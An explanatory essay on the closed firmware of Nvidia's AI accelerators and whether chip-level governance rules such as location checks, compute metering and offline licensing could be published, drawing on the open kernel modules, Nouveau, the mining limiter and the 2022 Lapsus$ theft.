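# Why AI chipmakers keep their firmware closed, and whether governance code on chips could be opened

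## What firmware on an AI chip does, and what opening it would mean

Firmware is software that runs on a chip's internal processors, below the operating system. Accelerators are chips built for AI computation, and the most common kind, the modern data-centre GPU, contains several of these processors. They start the chip, manage its resources, protect its secret keys and control which other code can run. Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, writes its own firmware, signs it cryptographically and keeps most of the source code secret.

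Several authors have proposed adding another kind of code, governance firmware, which reports, proves or limits what an owner does with an AI chip, under a rule set by a government, a treaty or a contract. An exporting country might want evidence that a chip has stayed with its buyer. Two rival states might each want proof of how much computation the other has used. Both the chip's owner and the party relying on the rule have reason to inspect this code before trusting it, but the chipmaker has commercial reasons to keep it closed. The question is whether a chipmaker can make the rule public while keeping the accelerator's design private.

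### From power-on to a running job

On Nvidia's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, a small security processor starts before any other part of the chip. It boots from read-only memory inside the GPU that nobody can change after manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this processor as the GPU's internal root of trust. A root of trust holds a chip's secret keys and checks the first code to run, and all later checks depend on it.

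Meanwhile, the server's CPU starts the operating system, which loads Nvidia's driver, the software through which programs reach the GPU. Once the security processor has finished starting up, the driver sends it the memory address of a firmware image, a hash of the image (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts the image, which checks a program called the resource manager and loads it onto the GPU System Processor. That processor initialises the hardware and allocates its resources at the driver's request. Applications, typically written for Nvidia's CUDA platform, can submit work only after these steps.

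The division of labour changes between generations. On Ampere, Hopper's predecessor, a signed program in the card's ROM verified the firmware for the other internal processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's page *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The driver also had to manage more of the stages itself than on Hopper.

Nvidia holds the signing key, the secret key that produces valid signatures. The company's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes secure boot as the mechanism that lets the GPU run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. An owner who obtained the complete source and changed one line could compile the result, but the GPU would not run it. The signature check does not block older versions, because their signatures remain valid. To block them, chips commonly keep a counter that can only increase and that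 sets the lowest firmware version they will accept (Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*).

Secure boot alone doesn't let a customer or inspector in another building check which code started. Attestation does this by having the chip issue a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, traces the procedure on an H100. According to the paper, Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU at manufacture, and during boot the chip mixes such a secret with hashes of its firmware to derive another key. The chip uses that key to sign a report of 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, then compares the records with reference measurements, the hash values that Nvidia's own service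 lists as correct. A match is good evidence that the chip is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia released, but the verifier still has to take Nvidia's word for what the firmware does.

### Where a governance rule could sit

A rule could sit at any of these layers, and the choice largely settles who can remove it.

Above the driver, cloud companies already collect billing records, power draw and network traffic for their own purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of 20 governance mechanisms, rates monitoring based on such records as deployable today. This monitoring needs no firmware, but it doesn't cover chips that owners run on their own premises. A rule in the driver would cover those chips, but the driver runs on the owner's CPU, so the owner can replace it.

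Putting the rule in GPU firmware adds the protection of the vendor's signature. The rule could also reach chips already sold, because Nvidia typically ships the resource manager's image with its driver releases, and an owner who installed an ordinary update could receive the new rule with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats firmware and driver changes as possible substitutes for new hardware.

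Read-only memory and fixed circuitry resist tampering best because they are hard to change, which also makes their flaws hard to fix. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives a sense of what such a flaw could cost by putting the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

### Reporting, metering and licensing

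Reporting a chip's location is the mildest of the main proposals. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a unique private key, and each server uses the delay to estimate the chip's distance. Several estimates define a region where the chip could be. An owner can easily slow the replies, but that only widens the region, and a regulator can treat too large a region as a failed check. Making replies faster than normal is a bigger problem, and a private fibre line might make that possible. The scheme fails outright if the owner can read the private key, because a chip in another country could then use it to impersonate the first.

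Proving how much computation a chip has done requires more of the hardware. The chip would need a meter and would have to sign the readings so that a regulator could compare them with a declared training run. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware interfaces expose them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering an adversary. Nvidia also switches performance counters off in its full confidential-computing mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, because readings can reveal what a customer's program is doing. A purpose-built meter might avoid both problems, but Ansari knows of no working prototype and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years before enough chips would have it.

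Licensing goes furthest, because it can stop the chip. Petrie's design, called offline licensing, runs as follows:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10^15, which a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz would use up in just under eight days.
2. At start-up the firmware looks for such a file. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and whether the serial number is higher than any it has already accepted.
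3. The firmware records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally.
4. The meter counts down. At zero the firmware halts all computation until the owner supplies another valid licence.

A regulator can disable a chip without a remote command by withholding the next licence file, so the design is close to a kill switch. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 policy proposal, combines the approaches and proposes that firmware deactivate or limit a chip that moves to an unauthorised area. Baker and colleagues suggest a softer variant, in which the owner's side grants its own licences and the verifying party only sees every grant.

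Petrie guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but noted that the necessary details of chip architecture are not public. The firmware recognises licences using the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware image, and only the chipmaker's signature protects that image. Whoever holds the chipmaker's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check. Petrie accepts that a thief or a disloyal employee could exploit this. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of revoking the vendor's keys so that the verifying party, rather than the vendor, approves firmware, which would be a much larger concession than publishing code.

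### Degrees of openness

People use "open" for several different arrangements. The table orders them roughly by how much a vendor gives up. RTL in the fifth row stands for register-transfer level code, the source code engineers use to make a chip's digital circuits.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What a competitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Whether the chip's observable behaviour fits its description; hidden functions stay hidden | Features and interfaces, many of which customers need to know anyway |
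| Source shown to reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | Reviewers can look for flaws and backdoors; everyone else relies on their report | Little, as long as the reviewers keep the agreement |
| Source published to read | Anyone can study the rule and look for flaws, but cannot confirm that a chip runs this code | How the firmware works, and whatever the code gives away about the hardware beneath it |
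| Reproducible build: anyone can compile the source into exactly the binary that the vendor ships | That the shipped binary comes from the published source | The same, plus the vendor's build tools and settings |
| Published RTL | The logic of the circuit; matching it to a physical chip takes laboratory work | The circuit design itself, for every block that the vendor publishes |
| Owner's right to load modified code | The owner can test the chip with altered code and run a version it has compiled itself | Little beyond the source, though the vendor loses control over what its product does |

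Even the top row would improve on present practice. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers with the access a hostile server operator would have, and found that 1,042 fields still returned values in confidential mode. No public documentation explains what each register does, so the team could only ask Nvidia to explain them. They also could not establish which internal processor produces the attestation report, because a talk at Nvidia's own conference named one and Nvidia's patents name another.

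The bottom row is hard to reconcile with governance. Advocates of open software usually count the freedom to run modified code as part of openness, but an owner with that freedom can delete the rule. This may be tolerable for reporting and metering, because altered firmware produces a different hash, which the regulator will notice as long as the root of trust measures it accurately. Baker and colleagues ask only that tampering with secure boot leave evidence. A licence lock has to prevent tampering, since by the time anyone notices, the chip is already doing unlicensed work. If firmware of that kind were opened, anyone could read it, but owners would have to be prevented from running modified versions.

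A chipmaker can also disclose a design without publishing it. Baker and colleagues mention confidentiality-preserving technology that would let an inspector test a design without taking it away, though the inspector would then need independent reasons to trust the machine that runs the test. They add that disclosure may harm chipmakers less than it appears to, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. That offers a vendor little reassurance, because a stolen design has not necessarily reached every competitor.

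### Why published source does not settle what a chip runs

Even if a chipmaker published the full source code of its governance firmware and independent reviewers found nothing wrong with it, an owner or a foreign government would still have to check that a particular installed chip behaves as that code specifies.

The binary has to match the source. A vendor could publish clean code and ship a different binary, or a corrupted compiler could insert a hidden function that isn't in the source, an attack the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. With a reproducible build, outsiders can detect a substituted binary, and comparing builds from independently trusted compilers helps against the compiler attack. Outsiders can also use a reproducible build to compute their own hash as the reference measurement, instead of having to accept the vendor's as they do today.

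The chip then has to attest that it is running that binary. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware at the start of the boot chain might report the hash of the approved version. They suggest that inspectors may have to open some chips and read the memory that holds the first-stage code, though they note that attestation should at least catch cruder substitutions. A chip might also run the approved firmware during the check and other firmware an hour later. Possible remedies for this include challenges at random moments, a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and electricity meters outside the chip.

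Last, the silicon has to behave as described, because firmware depends on the circuits for the meter readings and keys it uses. A laboratory can check this by stripping a chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit from the images. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors would test a random sample. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues describe the method as technically ambitious. The alternative is to rerun the design software that turned the source code into a layout, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores and may not give the same result twice.

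At this last step, publishing the rule starts to affect the accelerator's design. If the rule sits in a small security block, a chipmaker could publish the RTL of that block alone, and inspectors could limit their microscope work to it. But Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust might be a decoy, present on the chip without controlling anything, so inspectors would also have to establish how it connects to the proprietary circuits around it. Another proposal, flexHEG, would run the rule on a dedicated processor that monitors the accelerator's instructions and data traffic. That would draw a clearer boundary between what the chipmaker publishes and what it keeps secret, though Ansari notes that nobody has yet worked out how much performance would be lost by passing all the traffic through such a processor.

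## Nvidia's open driver and closed GPU firmware

Nvidia already publishes some of its GPU software and keeps the rest closed. In May 2022 it released the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs in the core of the operating system and has direct access to the hardware. Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Releases Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that it was using the MIT and GPL open-source licences, which let anyone read, change and share the code. The GPU's firmware stayed closed, and so did CUDA and the other user-mode libraries that applications call.

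*NVIDIA Embraces Open Source GPU Kernel Drivers, Starting In The Datacenter* (Killian, 2022) reports that Nvidia's refusal to open its graphics drivers had long caused friction with Linux kernel developers. Companies that distribute Linux also stood to gain from an open driver, because they could package and sign it themselves. Nvidia could open the driver without revealing much about how it worked, because its newer GPUs ran a large part of the driver on a processor built into the GPU.

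### What the open modules do and what they hand over

The driver package contains five kernel modules. The main one controls the GPU, and the others handle displays, memory that the CPU and GPU share, Linux's own graphics interface, and direct transfers between the GPU and devices such as network cards. According to Nvidia's driver manual, the company builds an open and a proprietary version of the modules from the same source code, and both work with the same user-mode libraries. The open version needs a GPU of the Turing generation (2018) or later because it depends on the GPU System Processor (GSP), which Turing introduced.

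The GSP uses RISC-V, an openly specified instruction set. Nvidia has split the resource manager into one half for the CPU and one for the GSP. Its engineers explained the split in a note that accompanied a batch of firmware files, which Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes. Once the GPU has started, a management request passes through both halves. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* sets out the message format:

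1. An application calls a closed library such as CUDA, which passes a request to the open kernel module, for instance to create a new object on the GPU or change a setting.
2. The module does whatever the operating system has to be involved in. It puts the rest into a message made up of a header, a number that identifies the function it wants the GSP to run, and that function's parameters.
3. The module places the message in a command queue. One message can fill at most 16 memory pages, so the module splits anything longer and marks the later pieces as continuations.
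4. The GSP reads the message, carries out the function in closed code and writes the result to a status queue.
5. The module reads the result and returns it to the library.

Anyone can therefore read which functions the module calls and what data it sends, but not how the GSP carries out those functions. File sizes give a rough idea of how much code Nvidia removed from view. The core of the proprietary module is 44 megabytes and the precompiled core of the open one is 6.3 megabytes, according to threedots.ovh, a personal technical blog. The difference overstates how much was removed, because the proprietary file also contains code for older GPUs and firmware for other processors on the card.

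Nvidia's stated reason for using the GSP is speed. *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains that moving tasks off the CPU can improve performance, because the GSP reaches the GPU's internals with less delay. Dave Airlie of Red Hat said in *nouveau*, a set of conference slides from 2022, that Nvidia had moved its "secrets" to the GSP, so the remaining kernel code was no longer secret and Nvidia could release it. This is an outsider's reading, but it doesn't conflict with Nvidia's. Nvidia credited the GSP's phased introduction over the previous year with making the open modules ready for production on data-centre GPUs at launch.

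According to Nvidia's manual, the change slowed GPU start-up, lengthened delays when entering and leaving power-saving modes, and slightly altered power consumption in some cases. Nvidia still announced in July 2024, in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, that the open version would become the default and that it now matched or beat the proprietary one in application performance. Grace Hopper systems, Blackwell systems and Nvidia's confidential computing work only with the open modules. Customers who run Linux on these AI systems therefore have source code for the kernel part of the driver.

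Neither half of the resource manager is yet a good place for a governance rule. Owners can replace the open half as easily as any other driver code, and Nvidia's manual includes build instructions. The signed half is unsuitable because owners cannot read its source code.

### How signed firmware held back Nouveau

Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, had for years depended on firmware that only Nvidia could sign. Its developers started the project in 2007 and reverse-engineered the hardware to learn how it behaved. But on the Kepler generation and earlier ones, they could devise their own way of initialising the hardware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*.

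In September 2014 Andy Ritger of Nvidia told Nouveau's developers that certain functions on the new Maxwell chips would be available only to firmware signed by Nvidia (Ritger 2014, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*). The firmware ran on small processors called Falcons. Ritger expected the list of restricted functions to grow slowly over later generations, and he suspected that the decision would be unpopular. He also wanted to find a way to give Nouveau separate firmware files that its developers could redistribute. They could still write their own firmware, but it would no longer have access to the restricted functions.

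In *Status Report*, a conference presentation, Nouveau developers said they needed signed versions of two firmware images. One switches the GPU between different programs' work, and without it the driver could not accelerate 2D graphics, 3D graphics or video. The other manages power, and without it the driver could not control the fans, shut down idle parts of the chip or change clock speeds efficiently.

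Nvidia published the signed graphics firmware for the affected Maxwell cards in February 2016, after developers had waited nearly two years, as Phoronix's *That Was Fast* reported. By the next morning, Nouveau's lead developer had 3D games running and had merged initial support into Mesa, Linux's main open-source graphics library. This is good evidence that most of the delay came from the missing signature, not the difficulty of writing the driver. According to XDC's *Nouveau Status update* (2017), firmware for the next generation, Pascal, came about a year after launch and still lacked the power-management image.

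Without that image, Nouveau could not run newer cards above their startup clock speed, so even a well-written driver would be slow. The project wrote on its website, *Nouveau*, that there was "little hope" of a solution. Airlie thought the limit made further work on the driver hard to justify, and by 2022 Nouveau had only one full-time developer. The signed files that Nvidia did supply were also special versions that had diverged from those in its own driver, so only Nvidia could really debug them.

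The GSP eased this problem. In 2022, Nvidia announced that Nouveau could use the same GSP firmware as Nvidia's own driver, which would let Nouveau manage clocks and temperature. Nouveau's developers needed a working binary, permission to distribute it and a description of how to call it, but they didn't need the source code. A government that relies on a governance rule also needs to know what the binary does, so the same arrangement would not be enough for a government.

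### Nova and the firmware's public interface

Nova, a newer driver written in the programming language Rust, builds on the same division. Engineers from Nvidia and Red Hat are developing it inside the official Linux kernel, where it has been from its first day, according to Krummrich and Hubbard's *Nova* (2026). Nvidia's 2022 modules never joined the official kernel, because they share code with the company's drivers for other operating systems and do not follow Linux's design conventions. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* states that Nova is intended to replace Nouveau on GPUs that have a GSP. In the long term, the developers also want to replace the resource manager in Nvidia's published modules, according to *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, IlSoftware.it's report on a talk Krummrich and Hubbard gave in Prague in October 2026.

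Progress on the Nova driver has been slow. In December 2025, Nvidia's John Hubbard submitted code to support Hopper and Blackwell chips. With this code, the driver could start the GSP firmware, receive one message from it and print the GPU's product name (Hubbard 2025, *gpu: nova-core: firmware: Hopper/Blackwell support*). IlSoftware.it reported that by October 2026 Nova could start the firmware on every generation from Turing to Blackwell and offered some basic functions, but running CUDA programs was still a future goal.

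Nova has also made the design of the firmware's interface more public. In 2025 the driver supported a single firmware version, 570.144. The patch *gpu: nova-core: Add base files for r570.144 firmware bindings* said that Nova's developers eventually wanted a more stable interface that was not tied to particular versions. Alexandre Courbot of Nvidia said that Nova would move to newer firmware "designed with the constraint of upstream in mind", where "upstream" means the official kernel. The agenda for the *Nova GPU Workshop*, held at the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025, included the future of the interface and a presentation by Hubbard on Nvidia's firmware plans for 2026.

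In the terms of the earlier table, this takes Nvidia towards a published specification, though not towards published source.

### What Nvidia has at stake

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres (Nvidia, 2026). Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. One percentage point of margin is therefore worth almost $1.2 billion a quarter. The results don't show how much of the margin depends on secret firmware, since Nvidia also sells networking equipment and has advantages in chip design and software. But if secrecy protects even a small fraction of the margin, the company has a strong motive to be cautious about opening its firmware.

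Nvidia has another reason to keep its firmware closed, because the customers with the most leverage to demand source code are also among those best placed to learn from it. Hyperscalers, the few cloud companies that buy data-centre chips in very large numbers, accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is about 56 per cent of those sales. In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia also lists large cloud companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, as competitors whose own teams design accelerated computing hardware and software.

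### The reasons for secrecy

Nvidia has stated some of its reasons for keeping code closed, but only in general terms, and outsiders have inferred others from its behaviour.

Protecting trade secrets is the reason with the clearest support in Nvidia's own statements. In its annual report, the company lists trade secrets among the main ways it protects its intellectual property. It warns that their theft or unauthorised publication could harm its competitive position and reduce the value of its investment in development. The warning covers trade secrets in general and doesn't single out firmware. Killian says Nvidia cited trade secrets and proprietary technology when it previously refused to open its drivers.

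The idea that the secrets lie specifically in scheduling and power management is an inference. It fits how Nvidia treated Nouveau, releasing the graphics firmware but holding back the power-management image for longer. But the same image controls clock speeds and fans, so Nvidia may also have worried about damaged cards or about buyers turning cheap products into expensive ones.

Nvidia also says that it licenses technology from third parties and expects to continue to. A company usually can't publish code that belongs to someone else, so the firmware might contain parts that Nvidia has no right to release. Outsiders can't check this from a binary. Nvidia was able to clear a large body of driver code for publication in 2022, although moving functions to the GSP would have let it keep any code it couldn't publish out of the release.

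Nvidia also describes the risk of patent suits without mentioning firmware. A successful claim could bring damages or an order to stop selling a product. The connection to source code is again an inference, based on the idea that a patent holder would find infringements more easily in readable source than in a binary. If this risk is serious, it grows with the amount of code and the number of techniques in it.

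The burden of supporting a public interface is better documented, because Nvidia's engineers have discussed it publicly. Ritger told Nouveau in 2014 that the firmware's developers assumed it would change in step with Nvidia's own driver, so he couldn't guarantee backwards compatibility. The open modules had the same restriction eight years later, since every part of the driver must come from the same release. Promising outsiders a stable interface would limit what Nvidia's engineers could change. But a company can publish source without making that promise, as Nvidia already does with the kernel modules, which it releases as a new snapshot with each driver version.

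Ritger put the word "security" in the subject line of his message, but the message did not explain what threat he had in mind. Security is a good reason to require signatures, which keep malicious firmware off the chip, but a weaker reason to keep the code secret, because signatures work just as well when everyone can read it. When Nvidia published the kernel modules, it argued that outside review would improve the driver's quality and security. Secrecy may still delay attacks when a flaw is hard to repair, for example in read-only memory.

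Outsiders also suspect that Nvidia keeps code closed to tie customers to its products. Nvidia's annual report lists software support among the main competitive factors in the market, so software does matter to sales. But that doesn't show that keeping the GSP firmware closed does much to tie customers to Nvidia. Programs written for CUDA depend on Nvidia's libraries and compilers, and publishing the firmware would not make those programs run on a rival's chip.

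Closed code can also enforce differences between products, as Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter did in firmware. Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks* reports that the developer of a reverse-engineered driver claims Nvidia's proprietary driver deliberately restricts GPUs by market segment. If he is right, opening the code would threaten those restrictions mainly where owners could also run modified versions.

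### Applying the reasons to a small governance module

A governance module could leave out the code that makes a GPU fast. Even offline licensing, the most demanding of the proposals described earlier, mainly needs a signature check, a counter and a way to stop the chip. The table compares how far each reason for keeping firmware closed applies to such a module and to the firmware that manages the whole GPU.

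| Reason for secrecy | Firmware that manages the GPU | Small governance module |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong, since the source would reveal how Nvidia runs its hardware | Weak for the rule itself, stronger for the code that reads meters or halts the chip |
| Third-party code | Plausible, but outsiders cannot check | Avoidable if Nvidia writes the module afresh or uses open-source cryptography |
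| Patent suits | Plausible, and the risk grows with the amount of code | Small, though methods of metering or attestation could still infringe a patent |
| Cost of a public interface | Strong, because the interface changes between releases | Strong, because a regulator would need the same interface for years |
| Security | Limited, because signatures protect published code too | Disputed, because the owner may want to defeat the rule and could study the source for flaws |
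| Lock-in and product limits | Plausible for product limits, weak for CUDA | Absent from the rule, unless Nvidia uses the same code to enforce product limits |

Trade secrets would be hardest to keep out of the module where it connects to the rest of the GPU. If the module measures computation by reading a counter deep inside the GPU, a reviewer can't judge whether the count is reliable without knowing which operations advance the counter, which do not, and whether other firmware can reset it. Those details would reveal part of the GPU's design. A location check would reveal much less, because it mainly needs a key, a signing function and a network connection. Nvidia could limit what it discloses by giving the module a few simple inputs, but reviewers would then have to trust the closed circuits and firmware that supply them.

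Publishing the module's source would also achieve little if Nvidia compiled it into the same binary as the rest of the resource manager. Outsiders could not reproduce the binary without the closed source, or rule out that the closed code changes the counter or skips the rule. The module would need its own binary, its own entry in the attestation report, and protection from the firmware around it. Nvidia has separated code before. It supplied Nouveau with a signed graphics image while withholding the one for power management, and it later moved much of a working driver onto another processor. But programs in separate files can still interfere with each other unless the hardware isolates them, and reviewers would want to examine that isolation too.

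Keeping the interface stable might burden Nvidia more than opening the source code. Nvidia can now change the messages between its driver and the GSP with every release, because it ships both the driver and the firmware. A regulator's licences and inspection tools would also depend on those messages, and Nvidia would not control them. The regulator would also have to approve a new hash for each firmware update, and a delay could hold up a security fix. A small module that seldom changes would keep this work manageable, which is another reason to separate it from the resource manager.

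Security is the one reason for secrecy that might be stronger for the governance module than for ordinary firmware. Most owners don't want to attack their GPUs' ordinary firmware, but an owner who wants to escape a licence limit has physical possession of the chip and perhaps a state's resources. Published source code would save that owner some effort, though an owner with such resources could probably reverse-engineer a small binary anyway. It would also save effort for the independent reviewers whose approval the other parties need. A rule that depended on its code staying secret would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival states.

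In its annual report, Nvidia objects to having such a module at all. The company warns that government requirements for chip tracking or throttling could introduce vulnerabilities, expose it to liability and reduce demand. It says that draft bills alone have already done harm, because after US legislators proposed mandatory features, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia replied that its GPUs had none. Buyers can do little to check this themselves as long as the firmware is closed.

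## Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter and the 2022 theft of its source code

Nvidia objects to governments requiring limits in its chips, but in 2021 it put its own limit into gaming cards. The limit applied to mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people to run a repetitive calculation that GPUs handle well. Miners judged a card by its hash rate, the number of these calculations it could do per second. They bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

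Nvidia announced the limit on 18 February 2021. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) wrote that the drivers for the RTX 3060, a gaming card due a week later, would detect features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and roughly halve the hash rate. He also announced Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), a separate line of cards for professional miners. These have no display outputs, so they are useless to gamers, and they run at a lower peak voltage and clock frequency to save power.

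Owners can replace a driver, but Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented them from removing the limiter. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes his statement.

In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had first gone on sale without it, so Nvidia's partners labelled the new ones "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, on the box and in shop listings, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards already sold kept their full hash rate. Nvidia reported in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that, by early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards it shipped from that generation had the limit.

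### Selling similar chips at different prices

A vendor that controls a chip's firmware can make two products from one design and charge more for the less restricted one. The signature check stops buyers of the cheaper product from removing the restriction.

The numbers in this example are invented. A chip costs a vendor $200 to make. A thousand gamers would each pay up to $400 for it. Five hundred miners would each pay up to $700, but only $350 if the chip mined at half speed.

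| What the vendor sells | Who buys | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| One version at $400 | 1,000 gamers and 500 miners | $300,000 |
| One version at $700 | 500 miners | $250,000 |
| A limited version at $400 and a full version at $700 | 1,000 gamers buy the limited version and 500 miners the full one | $450,000 |

The limit adds $150,000 to the vendor's profit without any change to the silicon. It only has to make the $400 version worth less than $400 to a miner, not stop mining altogether. If miners remove the limit, they will buy the $400 version and the vendor's profit will fall back to $300,000.

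Nvidia had tried to separate gamers from miners before. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), senior managers wanted to sell to miners during the 2017 mining boom while protecting the gaming business from them. Nvidia launched an earlier line of CMP cards, but nothing prevented miners from using gaming cards, and the company could not track which gaming cards miners had bought. The SEC concluded that mining had contributed significantly to the growth in gaming sales and that Nvidia should have told investors. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

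Without the 2021 limiter, miners would have had little reason to avoid gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the fastest of Nvidia's new CMP mining cards at 86 million hashes per second and 320 watts. An unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 million at 224 watts. At half that rate, 49 million, it would be well behind the CMP card. The comparison is rough, because the CMP figures came from Nvidia and the gaming figures from a mining website.

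CMP cards brought in $550 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. About $421 million of this came in the first half. By the last quarter, CMP revenue had fallen to $24 million, even though almost every new desktop gaming card had the limiter by then, so the limiter was not enough to keep miners buying CMP cards. It is hard to say how many of the earlier sales it caused, because gaming cards were scarce and some miners would probably have bought whatever they could get.

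Nvidia may also have wanted to protect its future sales. The Block's *Nvidia* (2021) quotes a filing in which the company warned that Ethereum's planned move to a system that doesn't need GPUs could increase resales of used cards and reduce demand for new ones. A used CMP card can't replace a new gaming card because it has nowhere to plug in a monitor. Ethereum made the move in September 2022, ending the mining that the limiter was designed to slow.

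Other companies also restrict hardware that customers have already paid for. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, a programme that sold licences to unlock functions in Intel's processors. This resembles the offline licensing proposed for AI chips, except that Intel issued its licences for payment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a US think tank, says that hardware mechanisms in the iPhone prevent owners from installing unauthorised applications.

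### The driver that lifted the limit

The mining limit failed less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale because of Nvidia's own mistake. In March 2021, Nvidia released a test driver that lacked part of the limiter, which let some owners mine at the full rate. The company said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it and could share it.

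The signature check did not block the driver, because Nvidia had signed it. The driver also had no expiry date, so Smith expected that miners could use it indefinitely. However, some of Nvidia's other checks still worked, and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia restored the limit for the RTX 3060 with a new driver at the end of April, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. For the other models that received the limit in May, Nvidia also changed the card's firmware to require a minimum driver version. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* explained that this kept owners from using older drivers that lacked the limiter. The counters that block old firmware on other chips work on the same principle.

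Nvidia kept the limiter's code secret, so outsiders learned of the mistake only when the cards mined faster. A vendor could make the same mistake with governance firmware. A signature would show a regulator who released the firmware, but not whether it still contained the governance rule. If the vendor published the source with a reproducible build, outsiders could check each release for the rule before the regulator added its hash to the approved list. Attestation would then reveal any chip running a faulty version, even if that version had a valid signature.

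### The theft of February 2022

On 23 February 2022, Nvidia learned that someone had broken into its network. The company told Fox Business that it had brought in security experts and notified law enforcement, and that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking it online. A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. SecurityWeek reported that the data probably included the email addresses and passwords of more than 71,000 employees, and also reported an apparent demand for $1 million.

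The group then wanted Nvidia to issue updates that would remove the mining limiter from its RTX 30-series cards, and promised in return to "forget about" a large folder of hardware files. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022), the group changed its terms on 1 March. Nvidia now had to make the drivers for all its current and future cards open source by 4 March, or Lapsus$ would publish all its files on Nvidia's chips. Forkast quotes the group as saying that this meant drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux, "from now on and forever".

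In its message, Lapsus$ said Nvidia could keep "the Verilog and chipset trade secrets... well, secret". Verilog is a language engineers use to write RTL. The thieves proposed much the same division as people who want open drivers for lawful reasons, in which the software is public and the chip design stays private.

By 3 March, Nvidia had not said publicly whether it would comply. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, written before the deadline, noted that the company had agreed to none of the demands and called the threatened release a potential "national security disaster". Nvidia said publicly that it expected no disruption to its business.

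Nvidia did publish its Linux kernel modules in May, about two months after the deadline. Despite the timing, the evidence that the theft forced the release is weak. The release was possible because Nvidia was moving driver functions to the GPU's own processor, work that had begun well before the theft. The release also fell well short of the demand, because it covered only Linux.

The demand for an official update suggests that the stolen files gave Lapsus$ no easy way to change cards worldwide. Firmware needs Nvidia's signature, which the source code doesn't provide. However, according to SemiAnalysis, Lapsus$ also claimed to be selling what it called "full LHR V2". If this was a working way to lift the limit, the files were more directly useful than the demand suggests.

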